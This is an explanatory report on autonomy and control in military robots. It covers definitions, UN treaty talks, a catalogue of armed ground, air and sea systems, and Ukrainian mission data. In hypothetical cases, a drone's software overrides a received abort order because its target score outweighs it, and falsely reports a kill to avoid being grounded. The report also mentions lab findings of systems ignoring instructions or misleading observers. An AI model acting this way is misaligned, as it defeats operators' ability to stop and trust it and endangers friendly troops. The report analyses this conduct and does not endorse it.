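# Autonomy, controllability and deceptive behaviour in military robots

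## What do autonomy, control, disobedience and deception mean in a weapon?

A military robot is an uncrewed machine that does part of a soldier's work, either steered remotely by a person or controlled by its own software. In the Second World War, Germany drove small, cable-controlled tracked demolition charges called Goliaths at enemy positions, and the Soviet Union steered tanks by radio. Today's military robots carry supplies, look for mines, watch borders and bring back the wounded. Some carry weapons: uncrewed ground vehicles (UGVs, land robots on wheels, tracks or legs) with machine guns, aircraft that a crew flies from a distant base, and loitering munitions, which wait in the air over an area, then dive on a target and destroy themselves.

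The line between robots and ordinary munitions is partly a matter of habit. A mine reacts to a footstep and a heat-seeking missile steers itself, but hardly anyone calls them robots. People usually mean a machine that combines sensors, software that turns the readings into actions, and some means of moving or shooting. It does not have to use artificial intelligence. Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on what it does rather than how it looks. As the Turkish news channel Anews pointed out in an explainer, some military drones are not autonomous weapons, and some autonomous weapons do not use AI.

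### Autonomy, function by function

Calling a military robot "autonomous" means very little without naming the function that is automated. A robot that fights has to move, search, identify what it finds, choose a target and fire, and engineers can automate some of these functions and leave others to a person. A drone may take off, hold its course and land by itself, but release a weapon only when somebody presses a button. A ship's defensive gun can't travel by itself, but it can pick out an incoming missile and shoot it down without anybody touching the controls.

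The usual degrees of autonomy refer to the two functions people argue about, choosing a target and attacking it. Under remote control, a person steers the robot and fires its weapon over a radio, satellite or cable link. Under supervised autonomy, the machine selects and attacks targets itself while a person watches and can stop it. Under full autonomy, it does so with nobody able to intervene. An autonomous weapon is one that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action, so the term covers both supervised and fully autonomous weapons. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive that governs these weapons, defines them the same way. Writers also describe a human as "in the loop" (a person must approve each attack), "on the loop" (a person can veto it) or "out of the loop".

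A lot of automation falls below that threshold. The Department of Defense classes a weapon as semi-autonomous even if its software finds, tracks, identifies and ranks potential targets, times the shot and guides the munition to its target, provided that an operator chooses what to hit. Software that steers a drone through the last part of its flight to a target a person has chosen is called terminal guidance. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an essay on the American law and policy site Just Security, gives Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of June 2025 as a case close to the threshold. Operators chose the final target groups on their screens, but the quadcopters could correct their flight path after losing the radio signal, pick out targets with onboard computer vision and detonate by themselves.

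The same hardware can also operate at different levels of autonomy. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones with an operator "on the loop", able to intervene in a mission that the drone could complete alone. Yet Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final call on each attack, which puts the operator "in the loop". A weapon's autonomy cannot be judged from a photograph or a sales brochure because, as Just Security concludes, it depends on the choice to let the weapon act alone as well as on its technical capacity.

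### What states have agreed, and what they have not

No definition of an autonomous weapon binds all states, and the working definitions differ. The US Department of Defense names two functions, selecting and engaging targets. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, in effect names the same two. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* adds that, as a consequence, users will probably not know who or what the weapon will strike, or when and where.

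States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a civil-society account of the talks, the word "identify" was among the most contested points of the September 2025 session. The chair's draft then covered systems that "select and engage" targets. By December, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft of the treaty's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, covered systems that "identify, select, and engage" them. If all three functions must run without a person, a manufacturer can argue that its weapon falls outside the definition because somebody on the ground identifies the targets, however freely the weapon then selects and attacks them.

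The group adopted a text by consensus on 4 September 2026. The Permanent Representation of Italy to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) described it as agreement among the treaty's 128 parties on the basic elements of a definition, and The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP report, described it as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. According to the United Nations' automatic, unofficial transcript of the session, the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said hours before the adoption that the paragraph was a "working characterization" based on what a system is capable of doing, whatever its designers' purpose. The Pentagon instead classifies a weapon by the modes in which it intends to use it. On the chair's reading, an Altius would seem to count as an autonomous weapon even if its crew approves every strike, while under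 the Pentagon's approach it need not.

The consensus is also shallow. At the same session, Türkiye recorded that it took the characterisation to be descriptive and open to later change. A week later, according to the transcript of a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced through fundamental changes at the last minute, and Russia said it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. In November 2026 the conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument but left open whether it will be binding, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reported. The Pentagon may also change its wording, since a presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave it 90 days to update the directive.

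Washington and the chair in Geneva agree that a person who sends a weapon against a particular formation of tanks has selected the target, while one who sends it against tanks in general has left the selection to the machine. This distinction can be unclear in use. In a hypothetical case in Just Security, a drone swarm is on its way to a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before it arrives. If the drones then hunt them down one by one, it is hard to say whether the commander is still choosing the targets.

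Control is what people can still determine about the weapon's behaviour, and how much of it is enough is a separate dispute. People exercise some control before launch, by limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and the rest after launch, by redirecting or stopping the weapon. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 included both kinds, along with a measure to keep a system from significantly altering its own mission parameters without human intervention. If the connection between operator and robot breaks, which is called a lost link, people lose the control they had after launch, and only the limits and instructions they set beforehand remain.

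### Five things that "going rogue" can mean

Journalists often say that an armed robot "went rogue" when it hits the wrong thing. The phrase conflates at least five different events.

A malfunction occurs when a part or program does not do what its makers built it to do, such as when a radio fails, a gun jams or a coding error corrupts a coordinate. A misidentification occurs when the software, or the person reading the screen, mistakes one object for another, though the equipment may be working normally. Unpredicted behaviour occurs when a working machine recognises what is in front of it and follows its program in a situation its makers and users never considered. Disobedience means acting against a valid order that the system received and was able to carry out. Deception means acting to create or maintain a false belief in someone else.

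A machine as simple as a mine can produce the first three. Disobedience and deception require more than a fault such as a broken wire. They require software that works towards an objective and treats an order, or another party's belief, as something that helps or hinders that objective. Neither requires consciousness or malice.

Official vocabulary does not make this distinction. The Department of Defense uses "failure" for any loss of intended function, and its list of causes includes human error, malfunctions, degraded communications, coding errors, cyber-attacks, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. It aims to prevent any "unintended engagement", meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to attack. This approach is sensible for a weapons programme, because engineers have to reduce the risk of a wrong strike whatever its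 cause. It is less useful for deciding whether a machine acted against its commanders, and the directive's glossary has no term for that.

Diplomats distinguish a weapon's reliability from its predictability, and the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep requirements for both. Reliability is how often a system does what it was designed to do under stated conditions, and predictability is how well people can say in advance what it will do in a given situation. A highly reliable weapon can still surprise its owners if they use it outside those stated conditions.

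A robot disobeys only when someone with authority gave a valid order, the robot received it and could have complied, and the robot's own objective led it to act otherwise. "Objective" here means whatever goal or score the software computes its actions from, such as the reward score a learning system is trained to maximise. A forged command from an enemy hacker is not a valid order, so a robot that ignores it is behaving well. If programmers wrote a rule that locks out abort commands in the last two seconds of a dive, the programmers made that choice and the robot is following their instructions. Whether a robot should refuse an unlawful order is a separate question, because such an order is not valid to begin with.

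The meaning of deception in a military robot depends on who is deceived. A drone that imitates a bomber's radar signature deceives the enemy, but it is obeying the commanders who sent it to do so. Military theory has a long literature on such ruses. A drone that gives its own operators a false picture of what it has done undermines their control, because they cannot correct what they do not know about. The enemy can also deceive the robot, with a decoy or a false navigation signal.

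### One truck, several causes

Suppose a brigade sends an armed drone over a road to attack enemy vehicles, and the drone destroys one of the brigade's own supply trucks. The wreck would look the same whatever the reason for the strike.

In one version, the operator marks the truck as a target, recognises it a moment later as friendly and sends an order to abort. A radio fault has already cut the link, and the drone continues the attack because its crew had set it to do so if the link was lost. This is not disobedience, because the abort order never arrived. The malfunction is in the communications, not the drone's software. An inquiry might still ask who chose that setting over "return home", and why.

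If a drone selects its own targets and its software classifies a truck with a pipe lashed to the roof as a tank with a gun, the error is misidentification. It is still misidentification if the drone needs a person's approval and the operator accepts the label "tank" without looking properly, but that case also involves automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough.

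Suppose the brigade instead tells the drone to attack any vehicle towing a certain enemy model of howitzer, and that morning the brigade's own soldiers have captured one and are towing it home. The software correctly identifies both the howitzer and the truck, nothing has broken, and nobody has countermanded the attack. The drone attacks the brigade's own soldiers, which nobody predicted, because the people who wrote the target description did not think of captured guns.

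The case changes if the abort order gets through. The drone's log shows that the order arrived intact twelve seconds before impact and that the steering worked. It also shows that the planning software gave the order a weight, compared it with the score for destroying a target, and kept the drone on course because the score was higher. This is disobedience, because all four conditions hold. It would not be disobedience if the order had arrived a third of a second before impact, too late for the drone to comply, or if a coding error had discarded the message, which would make the case a malfunction again.

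Finally, the drone reports to its operator that it has destroyed an enemy tank. In the version with the pipe on the roof, this report is false, but the drone is only repeating its original mistake. The report would be deceptive if the software had classed the vehicle as a friendly truck but reported a tank because the truth would have led the operator to ground the drone. A single log would seldom be enough to prove this, so investigators would want to run the software many times and see whether its reports become false when true ones would put it at a disadvantage. The drone can also send the false report without disobeying anyone, if nobody has ordered it to stop.

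### What kinds of evidence there are

Telling these versions apart requires radio records, logs and software, which armed forces and manufacturers guard. Accident inquiries come closest to getting this evidence, because investigators can question the crew and examine the machine. But the armed force that owns the robot often runs the inquiry and decides how much to release. The GGE on LAWS draft asked states only for effective "internal mechanisms" to investigate incidents that may break the laws of war. Türkiye said in its September statement at the United Nations that nobody should read the final text as requiring states to share source code or training data, which would contain the evidence of a machine's objective.

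Press reports appear sooner but rely on sources with something to gain. The Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, is the standard example. A 2021 United Nations report described the drone being used in Libya, without a data connection to an operator, against convoys and retreating fighters. Some analysts concluded that it had been fully autonomous, but the manufacturer disputes this, according to Just Security. Anews notes more generally that public information does not always show how much people were involved in an attack.

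Testers can repeat trials under known conditions, though armed forces and firms choose which results to show. In laboratory experiments, researchers have full access to the software and can demonstrate that a learning system will disregard an instruction or mislead an observer in a simulation, but this does not establish that a fielded weapon would do the same. A thought experiment can show that a failure is conceivable, but not how often it happens.

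Governments may also withhold policy that is not classified. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report of June 2026, described a revised American targeting doctrine that is unclassified but unpublished. The doctrine discusses future systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor. A Pentagon official replied that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. Both accounts may well be accurate, since the doctrine concerns the future and the official spoke of the present, but outsiders cannot check the official's claim. They also cannot fully check most reports of a robot turning on its own side. They can sometimes establish that somebody gave an order, less often that the machine received it, and almost never why the software did something else.

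## Which robots are built to kill?

Armed forces and manufacturers disclose more about a robot's hardware than about its software. Brochures, approval notices and parades show which gun it carries. On that evidence, fairly few military robots are designed to kill. Sentry guns, loitering munitions and explosive boats are designed as weapons, but many armed ground robots began as supply carriers or bomb-disposal machines and had guns added later. In Ukraine, where ground robots are now routine, they make far more supply runs and evacuations than attacks.

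A purpose-built robot differs from an adapted one in that it has no use without its weapon. A loitering munition is useless without its warhead, but a supply robot can still carry water after its machine gun is removed. Armed robots are hard to count because some don't fit clearly into either group.

### From the Goliath to the bomb-disposal robot

Both purpose-built and converted robots existed in the Second World War. The Goliath was purpose-built. The Soviet radio-controlled tank was an armed conversion of an existing light tank, and a crew drove it from a second tank at a safe distance.

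After the war, remotely controlled ground vehicles found more regular use in bomb disposal. The British Army began sending a tracked robot called Wheelbarrow up to car bombs in Northern Ireland in 1972, and American troops later took the TALON, a small tracked robot with a gripping arm, to Iraq and Afghanistan. The TALON's makers then replaced the arm with a machine gun and called the result SWORDS. The US Army sent a few to Iraq.

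Its successor, the Modular Advanced Armed Robotic System (MAARS), has a larger chassis that the British-owned company QinetiQ designed to carry weapons. QinetiQ shipped the first one in June 2008. MAARS weighs 167 kilograms, carries a machine gun with 450 rounds and four grenade tubes, and can travel up to about a kilometre from its operator. A crew can also convert it for bomb disposal by replacing the gun turret with an arm that lifts 54 kilograms.

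### The main systems

The last column of the table records how each machine came by its weapon.

| System | Country | Weapon | Date and status | Design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGR-A1 sentry gun | South Korea | 5.56 mm machine gun | Prototypes 2006; on the North Korean border, number secret | Purpose-built |
| Sentry Tech | Israel | 12.7 mm machine gun | On the Gaza border from 2007; combat use | Purpose-built, with a vehicle turret |
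| Phalanx | United States | 20 mm rotary cannon | On warships since 1980 | Purpose-built |
| MAARS | United States | Machine gun, four grenade launchers | First delivery 2008; army trials 2013 | Purpose-built, with a swappable arm |
| Uran-9 | Russia | 30 mm cannon, anti-tank missiles | Trial in Syria, 2018 | Purpose-built |
| Type-X | Estonia | Cannon of up to 50 mm, or missiles | On the market since 2020 | Combat vehicle with a choice of weapons |
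| Droid TW 12.7 | Ukraine | 12.7 mm machine gun | Approved December 2024, after combat trials | Tracked carrier and gun sold as one system |
| Droid NW 40 | Ukraine | 40 mm grenade launcher | From the same maker as the TW 12.7 | Carrier and launcher sold as one system |
| Zmiy Droid 12.7 | Ukraine | 12.7 mm machine gun | Approved for service | Adapted from a supply and demining robot |
| RATEL S | Ukraine | Explosive charge | At the front by January 2026 | General carrier, here a one-way weapon |
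| Harpy | Israel | Explosive warhead | In service since the 1990s | Purpose-built |
| Kargu-2 | Türkiye | Explosive charge | Reported in Libya, 2020 | Purpose-built |
| MQ-1 Predator | United States | Two guided missiles | First armed missions 2001; retired | Adapted from a surveillance aircraft |
| MQ-9 Reaper | United States | Missiles and bombs | In service since 2007 | Designed to carry weapons |
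| Kızılelma | Türkiye | Air-to-air missiles, bombs | Shot down a target drone in a test, 2025 | Purpose-built |
| Magura-7 boat | Ukraine | Air-to-air missiles | Combat use, May 2025 | From a family of explosive boats |
| Vision 60 with rifle | United States | Rifle | Trade-fair demonstration, 2021 | Adapted from a patrol robot |

### Guns that stay where they are

A sentry gun only watches a strip of ground and shoots into it. South Korea's SGR-A1 combines cameras, a laser rangefinder and voice recognition with a light machine gun. Its sponsors wanted it to replace soldiers guarding the border with North Korea. The maker, a Samsung subsidiary at the time, has denied reports that the gun can open fire by itself.

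Israel's Sentry Tech has a clearer record. The military set up pillboxes a few hundred metres apart along the Gaza fence. Each has a heavy machine gun under a protective cover, and a soldier fires the gun from a control room. Soldiers have shot dozens of people with the system, and the first reported killing was in December 2008. The mount derives from the Samson, a remotely operated turret for vehicles, and shares parts with it.

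The Phalanx is a close-in gun that serves as a warship's last defence against missiles and aircraft. It has its own radar and, once the crew has switched it to automatic, fires without anyone pulling the trigger. Cheap attack drones have since created demand for similar guns on land. In 2024 the Pentagon tested the Bullfrog, a rotating turret that uses a camera and computer vision to aim an ordinary infantry machine gun. In May 2025 Ukraine unveiled the Sky Sentinel, a turret that had already shot down a Shahed, the long-range attack drone that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. Each Sky Sentinel costs about $150,000, and a small town needs between ten and thirty for its defence.

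### Flying weapons and armed boats

Loitering munitions are the clearest examples of robots built to kill, because the robot is itself the weapon. Israel's Harpy circles until its sensor detects an enemy radar, then dives on the transmitter. The Kargu-2 is a quadcopter small enough for a soldier to carry, and it looks much like a camera drone with an explosive charge.

Many of the attack drones in Ukraine began as camera drones. Early in the war, Ukrainian troops bought cheap commercial models for reconnaissance and soon adapted them to carry explosives (Kirichenko, 2026, *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026*). Factories now build millions of such drones as weapons from the start. A type of drone can therefore go from adapted to purpose-built within a year or two and still look much the same.

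Larger aircraft went through the same change. The Predator flew as an unarmed surveillance aircraft in the 1990s, and the United States added missiles in 2001. Its successor, the Reaper, is bigger mainly so that it can carry more weapons. Crews on the ground fly both by satellite link. Both are slow propeller aircraft and easy targets for a modern air force.

The newest uncrewed combat aircraft are jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. Two American prototypes, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, made their first flights in August and October 2025. That November the Turkish company Baykar announced that its Kızılelma had shot down a jet-powered target with a radar-guided missile, and in December an Australian-built Boeing MQ-28 Ghost Bat did much the same. Both tests were on a range against target drones that didn't shoot back, so they show that the aircraft can carry and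 launch a missile, but they provide very little evidence of how the aircraft would fare in battle. Ground crews and fighter pilots are supposed to direct these aircraft, and how much the software does between their instructions will matter more than it did on the Predator.

Uncrewed boats have gone further in combat. Ukraine began with explosive boats, which an operator steers into a ship's hull. Kirichenko credits Ukrainian naval drones with sinking or damaging more than a dozen Russian warships, and Russia has withdrawn much of its Black Sea Fleet from Crimea. Crews then began mounting missiles on the boats. Unlike explosive boats, these can return after an attack. In May 2025, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Magura-7 boats armed with Sidewinder air-to-air missiles shot down two Russian Su-30 fighters, the first recorded case of sea drones destroying jets.

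### Armed ground vehicles

On land, the robots built for combat are mostly large. Russia's Uran-9 is a small uncrewed tank with a 30 mm cannon and anti-tank missiles, and it did poorly when Russia tried it in Syria. The Estonian company Milrem Robotics designed the 12-tonne Type-X for combat but lets the buyer choose its weapons, which can include a cannon turret, anti-tank missiles, mortars or a launcher for loitering munitions. The company's earlier and smaller THeMIS is a general carrier, but Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian robot survives artillery, mines and FPVs to save wounded soldier* (2025) lists it among Ukraine's combat robots when it is fitted with a gun turret called Burya.

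Ukraine's own armed robots are smaller and cheaper. Euromaidan Press (2024) reported that the Ministry of Defence had approved the Droid TW 12.7, a tracked vehicle with a Browning heavy machine gun, after combat trials. An operator controls it from a tablet. Spetstechnoexport, its export agent, claims in *Droid TW-12.7* that the robot has a top speed of 7 kilometres an hour, a gun range of up to one kilometre and a choice between manual aiming and "AI-assisted automatic targeting". Because it moves at a brisk walking pace in view of enemy drones, it is better suited to guarding a position than to attacking one.

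The turret has become a separate product. DevDroid, the Ukrainian company that makes the Droid robots, also makes a turret called Wolly. Khomenko's *Ukraine Arms “Ravlyk” Ground Robot With M2 Browning, Enters Combat Deployment* describes how the company fitted it to the Ravlyk, previously a supply robot, and named the combination the Droid Raw 12.7. DevDroid and Rovertech did the same with Rovertech's Zmiy, and the ministry approved that robot too, according to Ukrinform's *Zmiy Droid 12.7 armored combat robot approved for service*.

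It is hard to tell what a robot like the Zmiy is for from its chassis. Rovertech sells it as an armoured box on wheels that carries half a tonne. Other versions clear mines, and with a Wolly mounted on top, the same platform is a machine-gun robot. Euromaidan Press reported that in October 2025 a Zmiy near Pokrovsk brought out a wounded soldier through artillery fire, a mine blast and a drone strike, after its crew had lost contact with it for an hour and a half.

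Cheaper turrets are coming. *Defence Forces test strike UGVs equipped with two Kalashnikov assault rifles* (2026) describes Ukrainian units testing a mount that holds two standard infantry rifles and fits other wheeled and tracked robots. Its developers went from idea to prototype in under six months. Once a turret fits any chassis, every supply robot in a brigade could be armed, and a photograph of one carrying ammunition boxes doesn't show how it will be used the next day.

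Other ground robots are one-way weapons, much like the Goliath. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, describes operators driving them into Russian positions and detonating them. The state fundraising platform UNITED24 bought 50 RATEL S robots, chiefly to destroy armoured vehicles, and 16 SIRKO-S1 robots for cargo, evacuation, reconnaissance and demining (*66 Robots Purchased Thanks to UKRNAFTA Are on the Frontlines*, 2026).

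### Robots with legs

Four-legged robots with rifles attract a great deal of attention, mostly through appearances at exhibitions and exercises. At a US Army trade fair in 2021, the American company Ghost Robotics showed its Vision 60, a patrol and inspection robot, with a rifle on its back. Chinese troops brought a rifle-carrying robot dog to a joint exercise with Cambodia in May 2024, and China included armed quadrupeds in its military parade in September 2025. None of these events was combat, though an exercise does at least show that the gun fires and the robot stays upright.

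Orders are stronger evidence than displays that a military wants armed robots, but it may order robots for other work. The Indian Army, for instance, began using robotic mules in 2024, mainly to carry loads and keep watch in the mountains. All of these quadrupeds are general-purpose machines. Legs help on stairs and rubble, but a heavy gun is easier to mount on a robot with wheels or tracks.

There is even less evidence that humanoids are built to kill. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, launched a private project called the Army of Robots on 26 September 2026. He said that a humanoid would strike its first Russian soldier within six months, according to YAC News' *Fedorov, architect of Ukraine's Army of Drones, launches an Army of Robots* (2026). He announced this goal on the same day that he was recruiting engineers and asking for Western capital. It also implies that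 Ukraine had no humanoid fighting at the front when he spoke. The first jobs on his list are modest, such as reloading a machine gun, changing a battery and installing a sensor. A humanoid that reloads a gun is doing a soldier's work in combat, but calling it built to kill would be a stretch.

### How much of the work is combat?

Ukraine publishes the best figures on ground-robot use. Its forces recorded 7,511 missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Robots at work* (2026). The total since January passed 100,000 by 20 August and reached about 112,000 by the end of the month. October had a record 31,398 missions. The monthly figures in Слово и дело's *ВСУ впервые провели более 30 тысяч миссий с помощью НРК* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, add up to roughly 171,000 missions in ten months.

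Nearly all of that is transport. The ministry calls these "logistics and evacuation missions" because of how they are counted. Since December 2025, units have logged robot missions in DELTA, the armed forces' battlefield-management software, and verified missions have earned them points to spend on equipment. *DELTA expands* (2026), from the Ukrainian military's news agency ArmyInform, describes separate procedures for supply runs and evacuations. In the first two weeks, the system verified 4,300 supply missions and about 60 evacuations.

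The labels have not been consistent, however. In *Defence Forces expand use of UGVs* (2026), the ministry's figure of just over 9,000 for March covers "combat and logistics" missions, but the same figure later appears as a count of logistics and evacuation missions. The total may therefore include some attacks, but it can't be used to calculate the share of combat missions.

Two other sources do give a share, but their figures differ. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that in the 3rd Assault Brigade, which has a battalion for ground robots, about 95 per cent of the robots' tasks are supply or evacuation and only 2 per cent are combat. According to the same article, Khartiia, another Ukrainian formation with long experience of robots, also reports that logistics is their most important role. But in The Insider, an independent Russian investigative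 outlet, Major Volodymyr Rovenskyi, an army officer responsible for developing ground robots, put supply and evacuation at only 47 per cent, engineering work such as laying and clearing mines at about 25 per cent, and combat and "special objectives" at the remaining 28 per cent or so.

The officer's breakdown predates the great expansion in supply missions, since Small Wars Journal (2025) quoted its 47 per cent figure in September 2025. Its last category also mixes combat with unspecified other work. The brigade's figure is more recent and clearer, but it comes from a single unit. That unit has carried out some of the best-known robot attacks of the war, so its combat share is unlikely to be unusually low. The most plausible estimate of the combat share for 2026 is a few per cent. If 2 per cent held across the army, it would mean about 500 combat missions in August against 25,000 supply runs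 and evacuations.

UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* gives a much smaller number, "dozens" of assault missions so far. This figure covers attacks on enemy positions by robots with turrets, so it would exclude other combat robots, such as one that guards a trench or blows itself up under a vehicle.

The rise in the monthly totals should be read with caution too, because part of it may come from better record-keeping. Bidochko reports that the number of units using ground robots went from 117 to 230 between January and May, and each had a reason to log every trip once trips earned points. The totals also leave out failures. Six robots were lost trying to fetch one trapped Ukrainian soldier before a seventh brought him back alive after a 64-kilometre journey. A count of completed missions would include only the seventh. OKDIARIO's *Tras el récord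 de 17.000 misiones completadas en junio* (2026), a Spanish report on the June figures, notes that the ministry did not say how many robots it had lost.

By late August 2026, Ukraine had signed contracts for more than 22,000 ground robots that year, almost twice the previous year's number, according to *Defence Forces complete over 100,000 missions using ground drones* (2026). The ministry approved 67 new models in the first half of the year, but OKDIARIO notes that approval only permits units to use a model and does not mean that many exist.

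Russia has a smaller programme. Bidochko counts at least 32 Russian models, at least 20 of them with confirmed combat use. Ukraine's figures for Russian losses conflict. *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) compares that claim with the Ukrainian General Staff's tally of 3,213 for the whole war since 2022. "Hit" may include robots that survived, or the two offices may count differently. The claim covers at least some supply robots, since Ukraine says the losses are forcing Russia to use soldiers and armoured vehicles for deliveries.

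### What the armed ones have done

The few per cent includes an attack in July 2025, when the 3rd Assault Brigade struck a Russian dugout from the air and then sent ground robots towards it. The Russians inside wrote a surrender message on a piece of cardboard, and the Ukrainians guided them to Ukrainian lines, according to Euromaidan Press. Ukrainian officers quoted by Kirichenko said that later that year one robot with a machine gun held a front-line position for 45 days with no soldier stationed there. People had to maintain and reload it every 48 hours.

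In July 2026 an uncrewed boat carried a robot with a Wolly turret to the Russian-held Kinburn Spit, on the Black Sea coast. The robot rolled ashore and opened fire. Bidochko reports that the soldiers who ran the operation believe it was the first of its kind. Ukraine had sent commandos to the same place two years earlier.

President Volodymyr Zelensky said in April 2026 that ground robots and drones had captured a Russian position without any infantry. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) argues that ground robots face serious difficulties in an infantry role and do better at supply, evacuation and mine work, where being small, cheap and hard to spot matters more. Because people still operate them remotely, the robots save lives but do not greatly reduce the number of people an army needs.

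The largest reported robot assault is also one of the least certain. Russian sources claim that Ukraine sent 28 ground robots against positions near Lyman in late October 2026, and that Russian drones destroyed them. *28 robots for an assault?* (2026), from the Polish defence news site Defence24, lists the claimed force as 18 robots with two disposable anti-tank launchers each, two with automatic grenade launchers and eight with explosive charges. Ukraine's command had not confirmed the attack by 6 November. The corps said to have carried it out had described similar tactics in September, when its operators fired grenade launchers from robots at Russian positions, then drove them inside and detonated the robots there.

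If the account is accurate, most of those 28 machines were ordinary carriers fitted with infantry weapons. Each would have needed a working link to an operator. Defence24 notes that such operators see the battlefield through a camera close to the ground and depend on a drone overhead for the wider view.

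## What do armed robots decide for themselves in combat?

In the ground attacks that Ukraine has made public, the robots decide very little. Soldiers steer them, pick the targets and fire the guns. Some weapons do choose their own targets, but those with a long record have narrow jobs, such as shooting down missiles or destroying radars. With a growing number of drones, a person picks the target and the drone flies the last stretch alone.

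### One attack, step by step

An attack can be divided into eight steps: navigating to the area, searching it, detecting an object, identifying it, choosing it as the target, authorising the attack, firing, and aborting if things change. An infantryman does most of this in a few seconds without noticing the separate steps. On a robot, engineers can assign each step to a person or to software.

In September 2026 Ukrainian soldiers spotted six Russians moving towards their positions. Operators from NC13, a Ukrainian unit for armed ground robots, stopped the group with machine-gun fire from a Droid TW 12.7 robot, according to the manufacturer's account relayed in LB.ua's *Оператори NC13 показали як знищили штурмову групу росіян за допомогою НРК* (2026). Crews of first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers through an onboard camera, then attacked the Russians. All six were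 dead after about 20 minutes.

The operator of a robot like this drives it, watches the ground through its cameras, decides whether the figures on the screen are enemy soldiers, and fires. The turret's ballistic calculator helps with aiming. RBC-Ukraine's *Українські бійці провели штурм дронами та наземним роботом (відео)* reports that the Droid also has algorithms that detect targets and lock on to them. The lock keeps the gun pointed at a target, but a person still has to decide whether to shoot.

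The pilot of a drone with terminal guidance flies it by video, finds a vehicle and marks it on the screen. The software then compares each camera frame with the one before, finds the patch of image that matches the mark, and steers to keep that patch in the centre of the view until impact. The software does not need to recognise the patch as a vehicle. The pilot can break off the attack as long as the link to the drone works.

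A Phalanx crew has far less time. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last two kilometres to a ship in under seven seconds, which is too short for a sailor to study a screen and ask for permission. The crew therefore gives permission in advance by switching the gun to automatic. The gun's radar then searches the sky, its software compares each object's speed and course with the criteria for a threat, and the gun fires at any object that meets them.

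The Harpy acts alone for the longest time. It can find and attack radars whose locations were unknown at launch, as TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* notes. Its crew programs in a search area and the types of radar signal to look for. Once there, the munition compares the signals it receives with its list and attacks a match, without anyone having chosen that particular radar.

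| Step | Machine-gun UGV | Drone with terminal guidance | Phalanx in automatic mode | Harpy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigate | Operator | Pilot, then software after the lock | Ship's crew | Software, on a route set before launch |
| Search | Operator, often with a drone overhead | Pilot and reconnaissance crews | Radar and software | Radar receiver and software |
| Detect | Operator, sometimes with software | Pilot, sometimes with software | Radar and software | Radar receiver and software |
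| Identify | Operator | Pilot | Software, from speed and course | Software, from the radar signal |
| Choose | Operator | Pilot | Software | Software |
| Authorise | Operator or commander, at the time | Pilot or commander, before the lock | Crew, by switching to automatic | Crew, by launching |
| Fire | Operator | Software completes the dive | Software | Software |
| Abort | Operator, while the link works | Pilot, while the link works | Crew, by ordering the gun to hold fire | No operator after launch, in the original design |

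A person authorises the attack in every column, but with very different information. The UGV's operator permits a burst of fire at figures visible at the time. The Harpy's crew permits an attack on any matching radar in an area, perhaps hours before one switches on. The Harpy and the Phalanx in automatic mode are autonomous weapons because software chooses what they hit. The UGV and the drone are not. The time a machine spends acting alone is a poor guide to whether it is an autonomous weapon, since a drone may fly by itself for longer after a target lock than a Phalanx needs for a whole engagement.

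The Phalanx and the Harpy are practical because each attacks a narrow class of targets. The Harpy attacks radars, which emit a distinctive signal. The Phalanx shoots down missiles, and few other things fly straight at a warship that fast. Software has much less information for identifying a soldier in a wood.

### How people keep command

Operators command the robot mainly through a data link, which carries orders to it and sends back video and status reports. Either direction can fail alone, so an operator may see the target but be unable to steer, or be able to steer but have no video. Focus' *Без единого пехотинца*, citing the Ukrainian defence ministry, lists a signal relay as a standard part of a ground robot system, alongside the vehicle, the control station and the communications equipment. Crews need relays because hills and trees block radio signals.

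Designers have to assume the link will fail. If the robot's software receives no valid signal for a set time, it starts the lost-link behaviour that the robot's crew or makers chose beforehand. The robot may stop, go back along its route, circle while it tries to reconnect, or carry on with its task. An aircraft can also land or destroy itself.

Each choice has a drawback. A ground robot that stops in the open is an easy target, and one that drives home may lead enemy drones to its crew. Circling uses up the battery. Carrying on is the most useful choice against a fixed target such as a bunker, but the most dangerous if friendly troops are approaching. An armed robot can also have separate settings for movement and its weapon, so a UGV might drive home by itself but keep its gun locked until an operator reconnects. Armed forces seldom publish these settings, although they determine what the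 robot will do when nobody can correct it.

The crew sets limits on area, time and target type before launch, and these limits work without a communications link. The time limit matters because the commander's information goes out of date. A depot that held only tanks at dawn may hold ambulances by noon, and without a link nobody can update a munition still circling above it. These limits are nearly all the control people have over the Harpy after launch.

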